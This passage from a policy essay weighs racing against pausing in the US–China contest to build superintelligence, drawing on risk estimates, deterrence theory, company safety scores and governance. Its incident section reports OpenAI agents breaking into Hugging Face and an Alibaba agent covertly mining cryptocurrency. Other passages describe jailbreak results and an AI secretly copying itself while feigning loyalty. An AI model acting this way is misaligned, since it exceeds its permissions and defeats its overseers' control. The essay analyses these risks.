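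Laboratory staff who have spoken publicly since then tend to give higher figures. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger, who works on aligning Anthropic's models, added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", in a post that Noahpinion reproduces. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% but gave no date. Paul Christiano gave no number but sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon, Chivers (2026)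 reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

These statements should not be treated as a survey. Nanda and Irving spoke in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found people through its own contacts. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Palisade acknowledges that members of safety teams are overrepresented. People who think the risk is negligible also have less reason to give an interview about it. When the Swedish newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 researchers and experts about the risk of such a catastrophe before 2050, three mathematics professors at Chalmers put it between 60% and 80%. Others called the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to estimate the risk, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring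 risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate".

"Catastrophe" also means different things in different studies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI. They thought that, if nothing much changed, 18 had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. But an event could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, and humanity could recover from either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* used a much higher threshold, the death of more than a tenth of humanity. Its median expert put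 the chance of an AI catastrophe of that size by 2100 at 10%, if AI advanced rapidly by 2030. None of these figures can be used in the formula unadjusted, because the formula assigns catastrophe a value of zero, and a world that has lost a tenth of its people is worth more than that.

A harder problem is that d1 and d2 need separate values for racing and for pausing, and most estimates give one figure for both. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports an exception from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. We would also need his estimate of the risk with a slowdown. The study of 272 experts asked about two policies. With what it called pragmatic mitigations, the number of risks with a more than 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to 5. The study didn't compare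 racing with pausing, but the same method would work for that comparison.

Until somebody does this, we can at least see how much the answer depends on the risk assumed for racing. Suppose the chances of coming first are still 80% and 40%, and that pausing halves the risk no matter who builds superintelligence. If racing carries the survey's median risk of 10%, racing is better unless v is above 0.87. At Irving's 50%, racing is better only if v is below 0.29. At Williams's 70%, pausing is better even if a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction.

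The researchers in the AI Impacts survey were split on which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34% choosing a faster one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. About 70% had substantial or extreme concern about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, against 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. That difference seems to be weak evidence for racing, because 83% had the same level of concern about AI spreading false information, for example through deepfakes, and I doubt many of them consider that worse than extinction.

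### What does delay cost?

A mutual pause may also let people die whom superintelligence could have saved by curing diseases and slowing ageing. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives these deaths more weight than most do. He compares us to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because 170,000 people already die every day. He therefore rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette.

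His first model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have on average about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

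That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. It also assumes that the alternative is never building superintelligence. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay.

His later models therefore calculate how long to wait while alignment research makes a launch safer. If the initial risk is low, he generally finds that people should launch as soon as possible. As the risk rises, the best delay gets longer, but it is usually less than ten years unless the risk is very high and safety work is slow. If the risk is extremely high and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch. Waiting usually becomes more attractive if people care less about the distant future, because the centuries of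 extra life then count for less, or if they are averse to gambling with the life they already have.

Bostrom argues that the best time to wait is probably after AGI exists but before anyone deploys it fully. Researchers could then study the real system and might learn more in a few months than they had in years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and in many of his scenarios the best pause lasts months or a few years. This fits Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety work, and a racing country would be as reluctant to pause as to give up part of its lead. Bostrom's models leave out this reluctance because they assume one decision-maker sets the date for everyone, which no racing government can do.

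The harm done by delay is a reason for somebody to build superintelligence soon, but not in itself a reason for one's own side to build it first. Delay leads to deaths mainly when both sides pause, because if the United States pauses and China carries on, the technology may arrive almost as soon. Whether Americans then get the cures depends on what China does with them, and that should be counted in v.

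This changes the value of mutual restraint. Suppose both sides wait ten years and then launch superintelligence together with a 10% risk of catastrophe. Someone who cares only that humanity survives to enjoy it might value this at 0.9, as in the example. But on Bostrom's mortality figures, more than a fifth of the people alive at the start would have died before the launch. For people now alive, the value therefore falls to about 0.7, and h would have to be nearly 40%, instead of 15%, for restraint to beat racing. A permanent ban would be worth only 40/1,400 to them, or about 0.03, which is almost as bad as extinction.

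Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old mathematician, finds this line of argument alarming, even though he might expect to gain more from an early launch than a younger man would. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. His objection is fair against anyone who reads the 97% figure as advice. It is less fair against the models in which Bostrom recommends a pause, though those models also often favour speeding up development in the years before AGI.

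### Whose interests count?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts only people who are already alive. He says in a preface that he planned to consider future generations as well but set that aside. He also warns that other important factors would affect which timeline is best overall. In 2003 he showed that, if future people count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce existential risk.

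Suppose building superintelligence today carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and we can wait a year. Bostrom describes a 2021 model by Binder in which we should keep waiting until the proportional yearly gain in safety falls to the level of the background risk. For people now alive, the background risk is ordinary death, about one in 40 a year on Bostrom's figures, so waiting is worth it only if it cuts the AI risk by about two percentage points. For future generations, it is the risk that something else wipes out humanity first. If that risk is one in a thousand a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a cut of a tenth of a percentage point would be enough.

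*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds, to its author's surprise, that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even higher risks. This weakens the hope that leaders' fear of death will keep them cautious. Bostrom points out that older people have more reason to hurry, which would apply to Trump, who is 80, and Xi Jinping, who is 73.

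A government that considers only the national interest will worry less about how delay harms foreigners, but it will also set v low, because its own citizens would lose their freedom if the rival won. At v = 0.2, racing scores 0.58 in the worked example and pausing scores 0.44, and h has to reach about 31% before pausing is better.

If everyone alive counts equally, v should usually be higher. Most people are neither American nor Chinese, and many of them would live under somebody else's superintelligence whoever won. A Kenyan might prefer an American victory without thinking that a Chinese one would be half as bad as extinction. At v = 0.8, pausing is better in the example even with no chance of mutual restraint.

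Concern for future generations favours caution if the worst that a rival could do is temporary. Eighty years of foreign tyranny would be a small part of a human history that might last for millions of years, so v would be close to 1. Pausing would then score about 0.78 and racing 0.68. But if Aschenbrenner is right that AI could make a dictatorship permanent, all those future generations would live under it. If their lives were barely worth living, v would be close to 0, and the same concern would favour racing unless h was above 37%.

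## How bad would the world be under a rival that controlled a superintelligence?

Suppose China builds the first superintelligence and keeps control of it. The result would be a permanent worldwide tyranny only if the Chinese government could dominate everyone else and wanted to rule them harshly, and neither is certain.

### Could it dominate the world?

Automated research is supposed to bring the winner economic and then military superiority, but the winner would still have to overcome its enemies' nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman argue that no military advantage would be decisive if a nuclear power could still credibly threaten to retaliate.

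Aschenbrenner thinks that sensors and swarms of drones could remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he says the winner could "obliterate the military power of a rival without taking significant casualties". The same work quotes *Superintelligence Strategy* comparing the winner to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, although the Aztecs, unlike a nuclear-armed rival, could not destroy their attacker's cities.

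The political scientist James Fearon makes the most detailed case against Aschenbrenner's view, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that AI could cancel nuclear deterrence only by enabling a first strike that left the victim unable to retaliate or by providing a near-perfect defence against retaliation.

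A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the attack. The victim could make it harder by adding decoys or choosing routes at random. Even a superintelligence can't predict a coin toss without detailed information about it. If AI made the oceans transparent, the United States could move its missile submarines to Lake Superior, and Russia could use Lake Baikal. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't rule out retaliation. Smugglers get huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and Fearon asks why they couldn't do the same with small nuclear devices.

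How sure of success would an attacker need to be? *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for an ordinary nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the victim's whole arsenal, V the value of winning, and D the damage that the attacker suffers if the strike fails. Leaving out a fixed cost, a strike is worthwhile if

πV > (1 − π)D

To justify a strike with a 50% chance of success, winning has to be worth more than the damage from a failed strike. At 90% it has to be worth more than a ninth of that damage, and at 99% about a hundredth. A superintelligence could therefore tempt a reckless ruler without guaranteeing success, but the ruler would need good reason to believe the chance was that high. Fearon doubts that anyone could reliably estimate it for an untested operation with so many parts. *Strategic Preemption* reaches a much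 grimmer conclusion about the AGI race, but only because it makes assumptions Fearon disputes, that the leader would dominate completely and that the loser would have no second strike.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, also doubt that nuclear arsenals would be easy to defeat, though they are less sure than Fearon. The weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, and missiles can run on technology that 1950s engineers would have recognized. Physics limits how far a submarine's engine noise carries through churning seawater. But an attacker might be able to hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

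The main weakness in Fearon's case is that his countermeasures may take too long. Moving submarines into lakes or hiding warheads abroad could take years, and Fearon says how fast a country could do this would depend on politics and organization. A country that was losing an intelligence explosion might have only months. He also concedes that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he thinks we might then have much bigger worries than nuclear weapons.

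Most of those who doubt that superintelligence would give a rival a decisive advantage study war, while most who believe it come from the technology industry. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, complains of "a great deal of hype", especially among people who work in AI. Specialists in deterrence know more about submarines, but they have no more experience than anyone else of an adversary with millions of tireless AI scientists. Their doubts should make us less confident in a decisive advantage, but we shouldn't dismiss the possibility.

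### How long a lead would it need?

Arguments for racing often treat superintelligence as a threshold that one country crosses before the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest imagining a series of capability levels instead. An AI at level 30 might easily overwhelm a country whose best AI was at level 15, yet have no decisive advantage over one at level 29. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* similarly argues that the United States would not become supreme merely by reaching superintelligence a week before China. The advantage depends on the size of the gap, so China is unlikely to lose its standing if its AI always remains nearly as good.

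Reaching AGI first would let China dominate the United States only if China also got far ahead and stayed there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons why a leader might struggle to do so. Extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it easier to catch up with the frontier than to advance it. The laggard can also train its own models on the leader's outputs, or steal the leader's model. They put the AI companies' security in 2025 at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five can withstand the best-resourced states. An intelligence explosion could still open a large gap, particularly if each generation of AI found better algorithms for training the next.

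Turning better AI into a better army also takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and concluded that AI is unlikely to bring quick military dominance. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones, and robotics has progressed too slowly for AI to build them rapidly. Fearon adds that even with a brilliant design for a drone swarm, factories still have to build the drones and the army has to reorganize to use them, which involves thousands of decisions by people with conflicting interests.

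Historical evidence of this kind is a good guide to AI that spreads through an economy as electricity did. It is a weaker guide to a superintelligence, which could design the factories, run the robots that built them and make many of those decisions itself. The sooner robots can work without people, the weaker the evidence is.

Even an enormous advantage may not be enough to subdue people who resist. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being far stronger than its opponents. Nobody has brought the Sentinelese, a tiny Stone Age community on an island in the Bay of Bengal, into the modern world. But outsiders could easily conquer the island if they were willing to kill its inhabitants. Mateusz doubts that a country could impose its values without doing morally unacceptable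 harm, but the people who most fear a rival's victory expect the rival to accept harm that they would not.

### What if it couldn't disarm its enemies?

If nuclear deterrence survived, a country that lost the race could still protect its own territory. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a minuscule economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, it would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it. Now the United States, despite having thousands more warheads, cannot safely invade North Korea and has not been able to coerce it into giving up its weapons. Fearon compares war before the bomb to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about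 the outcome.

Americans would probably care more than China about keeping Chinese troops out of California, but perhaps not about Taiwan. Goldstein and Salib expect that the United States would lose much of its ability to project force abroad, since it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over, for example, Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. The superpower might start conflicts with impunity as long as it left nuclear states alone. An American victory in the race would put China in a similar position.

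The harm from a rival's victory would vary greatly from country to country. An American might lose influence and prosperity but keep the Constitution, while someone in Taiwan might lose everything that the race was supposed to protect. Nuclear weapons are also little use against a rival that offers benefits instead of threatening force. A country that could cure cancer or triple its partners' incomes might persuade governments to accept its terms peacefully, as Amodei hopes the democracies will do.

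Even if deterrence survived, the world could be more dangerous than it is now. Goldstein and Salib warn that frightened states might give more people the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically after an attack. Rendall and colleagues note that the Soviet Union had such a system, and think that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A rival could therefore cause a nuclear war just by making other states fear that it was about to conquer them.

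If no lead is conclusive, a country can also prepare to come second. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) proposes deterring conflict by making a country's AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, drawing on what stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

### Could its rule last for ever?

Aschenbrenner argues that obedient robots and AI surveillance could protect a dictator from coups and revolts. AI systems could also replace civil servants, who can leak, strike or work badly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-enabled coups* that even today's dictators rely on civil servants. A worldwide regime would also have no foreign enemies left.

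The remaining limit on a ruler is death. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that AI could preserve a ruler's goals long after the ruler died, because software does not age and can copy itself exactly. He calls this value lock-in, and it need not involve cruelty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention his word "mistopia" for a future that is permanently worse than it could have been because someone fixed the wrong values in place too early. A well-meaning democracy could also do this if it were confident enough that it was right.

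A regime that controlled its first superintelligence might still not last for ever, because it might lose control of a later one. Suppose the chance of this was one in a thousand each year. The regime would then have only a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years, and almost no chance of lasting ten thousand. To last for millions of years, it would have to reduce the annual risk to almost zero. But its subjects might not survive its fall, so the prospect of that fall would be little comfort to them.

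A government also doesn't need to win the race to use AI against its own people. Obedient police robots and automated informers may require much less capability than conquering the world, and China could have them even if it came second. An American victory would then spare the Chinese a permanent dictatorship only if the United States was willing and able to overthrow it. Racing can stop a tyranny from spreading, but this is a smaller benefit than preventing the tyranny.

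### Would a ruler with nothing to fear be cruel?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks a rival's rule might be much less bad than people expect. He considers a case he thinks unlikely, in which AI compresses thousands of years of technological progress into a few years and still does what its owner wants. He argues that Xi Jinping put Uyghurs in camps for fear that they would revolt. Nobody could revolt against the owner of such a technology, so the owner would have no reason to put anyone in a camp. There would also be so much wealth that fights over its distribution would seem unimportant, and the ruler could let everyone enjoy it while giving up almost nothing.

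Alexander makes an exception for sadists, who would want to hurt people even with nothing to gain, and for some ideologues. He thinks that Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg all have enough decency to clear this "low bar", and that the people who don't are far from the cutting edge of AI. He therefore thinks the choice among the three matters too little to justify any reduction in our chance of survival. He considers a rival's victory much closer to one's own victory than to extinction.

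Alexander starts from the same premise as Aschenbrenner, that nobody could overthrow a ruler with superintelligence. Aschenbrenner infers that the ruler's oppression would never end, while Alexander infers that the ruler would have no need to oppress anyone. Both could be right about what follows from invulnerability, since it would remove the usual motive for oppression as well as the usual reason to stop. They disagree about what powerful people want once they feel safe.

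The exception for ideologues is bigger than Alexander makes it sound. Hitler's government murdered millions of Jews who were no threat to it, even though this somewhat hurt its war effort. Greater wealth and security would not have removed its reasons for killing them. Less murderous governments also want things that abundance can't supply, such as national unity, religious conformity or reverence for the leader. Someone who thinks dissent is a moral sickness might feel obliged to cure it, and superintelligence would let them do so more thoroughly.

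Abundance could also make people less useful to their rulers. Governments have often educated their subjects and kept them healthy partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all the work, only the ruler's generosity would protect everyone else. That might be enough, since letting people flourish would take so little of the ruler's wealth, but the ruler and any successors would have to remain generous.

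Alexander says little about how a government that has just pulled ahead would behave in the months or years before abundance arrives. It still has enemies, and it may fear them more than ever because they have a motive to attack before it is too late. It might commit terrible crimes before it feels secure enough to be kind.

These objections don't show that Chinese rule would be nearly as bad as extinction. Xi is not Hitler, and most people in China today have lives worth living. But they do show that how bad Chinese rule would be depends on the character of a few people after they have gained more power than anyone has ever had, and we have little evidence about that.

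### Would one's own side be better?

The same uncertainty applies if the United States wins. Katzke and Futerman quote Aschenbrenner's hope that Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", and reply that the Framers' checks and balances may not work on a source of power this large. If nothing could effectively restrain the people in charge of it, the best outcome might be enlightened despotism, which the Framers were trying to avoid.

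Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, and that they could succeed even in established democracies. In a passage that Fearon cites, they describe AI workforces that are loyal to one person, sometimes in ways that are hard to detect, and that may control armies of robots and drones. The same mechanism was supposed to make a foreign dictator permanent. Today, an American president who tried to cancel an election would need thousands of people to cooperate, and many would refuse. Obedient machines would remove that protection in the United States as well as in China.

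Fearon sees a further problem with answering his doubts about domination by imagining ever more powerful AI. If AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, he says, racing to get it first would make little sense, because no safeguards would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with it.

There are still good reasons to prefer an American victory. The United States already has elections, independent courts and a free press, which people could use to constrain an AI project while it was being built. China would have to create such institutions first. The difference between a victory by one American company and a victory by another is harder to see. Both answer to the same courts, and if either escaped the courts' control, a few executives in California would have power over the rest of the world.

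The stakes depend on how much worse a Chinese victory would be than an American one. Suppose that life under a free superpower scores 100, life under a permanent tyranny 20 and extinction 0. If an American victory would certainly preserve freedom and a Chinese one would certainly end it, the Chinese victory is worth a fifth as much. If the American victory instead has a 30% chance of ending in tyranny, its score falls to 76, and the Chinese victory is worth about a quarter as much. So a substantial danger of tyranny at home changes the comparison surprisingly little. The comparison changes much more if the two countries' prospects are similar. With a 60% chance of tyranny after an American victory and 80% after a Chinese one, the scores are 52 and 36, and the Chinese victory is worth nearly 70% as much.

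Racing could also increase the danger at home. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence fit for a democracy would have to refuse some of its operators' orders, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones, and that deciding which ones to refuse requires philosophers and lawyers as well as engineers. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that govern an AI's behaviour. A project built quickly and in secret would leave less time for this work and give the public less chance to object.

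Even a small effect of this kind could decide a close case. In the earlier example, racing scored 0.62 and pausing 0.57 for someone who thought a rival's victory half as bad as extinction. If haste and secrecy made victory worth a tenth less than it would be after a pause, racing would score 0.56, and pausing would be slightly better.

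## Is a rival more likely to lose control of its system?

Some supporters of racing fear that China would be careless as well as tyrannical. If Chinese developers were much more likely to build a superintelligence that nobody could stop, the case for racing might hold without any claim about tyranny.

The worked example put the rival's risk of catastrophe at 40% if one's own side races and 30% if it pauses. If both figures were 20 points higher, racing would be better unless v, the value of a rival's victory, was above 0.91 instead of 0.67. If they were 20 points lower, the threshold would fall to 0.53. If the rival's risks were above 65% and 55% respectively, racing would make catastrophe itself less likely, because keeping the rival from coming first would reduce the risk by more than rushing increased it. Even someone who thought Chinese rule as good as American rule would then have a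 reason to race. But the rival would have to be about twice as dangerous as a hurried American project (30% in the example) and more than five times as dangerous as a careful one (10%).

### How do the companies compare?

The broadest comparison of companies on a single scale is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president, Max Tegmark, is a critic of racing to AGI. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4 is an A and 1 is a D.

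| | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic (US)** | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| **OpenAI (US)** | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| **Google DeepMind (US-owned)** | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| **Meta (US)** | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F |
| **Z.ai (China)** | 0.88 | F | D- | F |
| **Alibaba Cloud (China)** | 0.87 | F | D- | F |
| **xAI (US)** | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
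| **DeepSeek (China)** | 0.47 | F | F | F |

The ninth company, Mistral of France, came last with 0.33. The five American companies average 1.78, roughly a C minus, and the three Chinese ones average 0.74, roughly a D minus. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is almost twice the gap between the American and Chinese averages. On these scores, someone who fears a careless winner should worry about xAI at least as much as about Alibaba.

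The index depends heavily on what companies publish. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, while Z.ai and four of the American companies did. Some indicators also fit Chinese companies badly, such as whether they report to a G7 process, since China is not in the G7. A company that tested its models carefully without publishing the results could get an F. But limited disclosure doesn't fully explain the low Chinese grades. The institute found that none of the three companies had published a full safety framework, and it described leaving existential safety entirely to the government as "complete passivity". The Chinese companies are not catching up either. Z.ai ranked ahead of Meta in the previous index, as Fortune (2025) reported, but both Z.ai and DeepSeek have since lost ground.

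Tests of the models themselves also favour the leading American companies. In 2025, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, tested models from 15 developers around the world. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models consistently scored above 80 for their safeguards, while Google's models did not. A Chinese group has no obvious reason to flatter American companies, so its result deserves some weight.

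The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a larger gap when it evaluated DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The center is not a neutral judge of a Chinese rival, but its finding is consistent with Concordia's.

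Most of these tests measure whether an outsider can make a model do harm. They are weaker evidence of whether a model will act on its own against its developer's intentions. Concordia did test honesty, because a dishonest model might misrepresent its abilities or plans. Only four models scored above 80. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control "stagnates".

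Chinese developers have also had less reason to be careful, because their models have been weaker. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that Chinese officials treated the safety of foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which others build, as a distant concern while China's models lagged. They are paying more attention now that the models are approaching the frontier.

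Some companies may be changing in the same way. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports Z.ai's claim that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 software security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it delayed publishing the weights, the numbers needed to run the model, because of the danger to cybersecurity. American companies had already restricted their most capable hacking models. A country's conduct with weaker models is therefore an uncertain guide to how it would behave while building superintelligence.

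### What do the two governments require?

In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" (quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, 2026). He also called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies told DigiChina that this was his first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but she doubts that it shows concern about alignment. Chinese officials have long said that AI must be "controllable", a word that can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

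The 2025 version of the Chinese government's AI Safety Governance Framework covers both people who misuse AI and AI that evades its creators, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). It sorts risks into five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. But the framework is not binding, as the Carnegie Endowment points out. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator behind it, has preferred to update it every year rather than make new laws, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains. A third version had appeared by late September 2026.

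Officials and their advisers do not seem to consider the danger urgent. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report by a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted that AGI might escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely to happen soon. They take more interest in the nearer problem of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* covers a report that proposes eight new standards for agents. The proposals mainly address problems such as data leaks, but also include limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

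Voluntary commitments have done little to fill the gap. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy. DeepSeek did not join the second round of a set of domestic commitments. However, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab published evaluations of dangerous capabilities that drew on best practice from other countries.

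American developers do not face strict rules either. A June 2026 executive order began setting up a classified process for evaluating models' cyber abilities, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* calls it "voluntary, contested, and incomplete". No single American institution is clearly responsible for evaluating models or deciding on their release, and China has a similar problem. Neither government requires a company to prove it could control a superintelligence before building one.

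### What do the incidents of 2026 show?

The most serious known failure of control happened at an American company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents acted against their developers' intentions, but people could still stop them, so this was only a partial loss of control. Amodei admits that Anthropic has had milder incidents.

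Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores in the Future of Life Institute's index, which uses evidence collected through June 3. Reported incidents at the two companies wouldn't by themselves make those grades worthless, because both run some of the most capable agents in the world and publish more about what goes wrong. A simple count of incidents would favour developers that have weak models or don't report their problems.

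At least one Chinese case is public. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by researchers linked to Alibaba, reports that during training, an experimental agent called ROME opened a hidden connection from Alibaba's cloud to an outside computer and used processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do either. The researchers found out from a firewall alert and first suspected an ordinary security breach. The incident was much less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, but it was the same kind of failure.

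Other Chinese incidents may have gone unreported, so we shouldn't infer much from how few we have heard about. For information sharing, Z.ai and Alibaba received a D in the index and DeepSeek a D minus, compared with a B plus for Anthropic and a B minus for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If we assume a 50% chance that a company has had a serious incident, and it would disclose nine out of ten such incidents, its silence lowers that chance to 9%. If it would disclose only one in five, the chance falls only to 44%.

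Misuse is different from loss of control. Axios mentions researchers who found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. That is a good reason to worry about who has access to such agents, but agents that attack a target on instruction are still under human control.

### Would the Communist Party pull the plug?

The Chinese Communist Party may have a stronger motive than any American company to keep AI under control. Victor Shih, who directs the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, made this argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih says that Party leaders will accept slower growth and even deaths to preserve their power, and that they fear somebody inside or outside the Party will use AI to seize it. He cites a Davos speech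 in which Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier likely to oversee any large AI project, said that China must develop the brakes along with the technology.

Shih expects the Party to put people in every government agency and company that uses advanced AI, ready to stop it if necessary. He is "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters can already shut its AI down. This is a reasonable inference from the fact that every major Chinese internet company has such a team.

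Even if the Party cared nothing for humanity, it would not want a superintelligence to overthrow it. American executives don't want to die either, but the Party might become alarmed sooner, over a fault that an American company would see only as an embarrassing flaw in a profitable product.

The brakes Shih describes are mainly for stopping subversion. When Patel asked what would make DeepSeek's team act, Shih suggested a flood of material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, that spread too fast for the censors. That would be easy to notice, but a misaligned AI might keep praising the Party while secretly copying itself to other computers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) similarly warns that the Party's political goals are central to its approach to AI, and that some of what it considers safe would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

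A shutdown also works only on computers that the company controls. According to *Red Lines* (2026), at least seven Chinese developers now make powerful systems with open weights. Anyone can download and run such a system, so DeepSeek, for example, cannot shut down a copy running on someone else's computers in Brazil.

Another objection is that officials in authoritarian systems hide bad news. Some of the evidence comes from Shih himself, who says that nobody would dare to contradict Xi in the small groups that now make most policy, and that Xi purges officials who stall. He also says that the Party may reject a good policy if it would make scientists more independent. Yet independent scientists are the people most likely to notice that an AI has become dangerous, and their warning would be unwelcome because Xi personally wants to beat the United States in technology.

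The start of the Covid pandemic illustrates both Shih's argument and the objection. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning his colleagues about a new illness. Three weeks later the government locked down Wuhan, a city of 11 million. It was slow to listen, but then acted more forcefully than almost any democracy would have. A three-week delay, already terrible in a pandemic, might be fatal with a superintelligence.

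The Party could avoid this problem by letting on-site staff stop a system without asking permission. But an engineer might still hesitate and hope the trouble would pass, because shutting down a national champion over a false alarm could end their career. Chinese authorities are more open about dangers that don't embarrass them. In March 2026 the national cybersecurity emergency team warned the public about flaws in a popular agent called OpenClaw, and the Ministry of State Security then published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the manual drew more than a million views on one social network.

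American researchers can go to the press, as Jacob Coxon did after resigning from Anthropic. Their companies' internal checks are less clear. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI's leaders can override the company's Safety Advisory Group. The institute also says it doesn't know which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. The US government can still intervene. In June 2026, within days of the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security.

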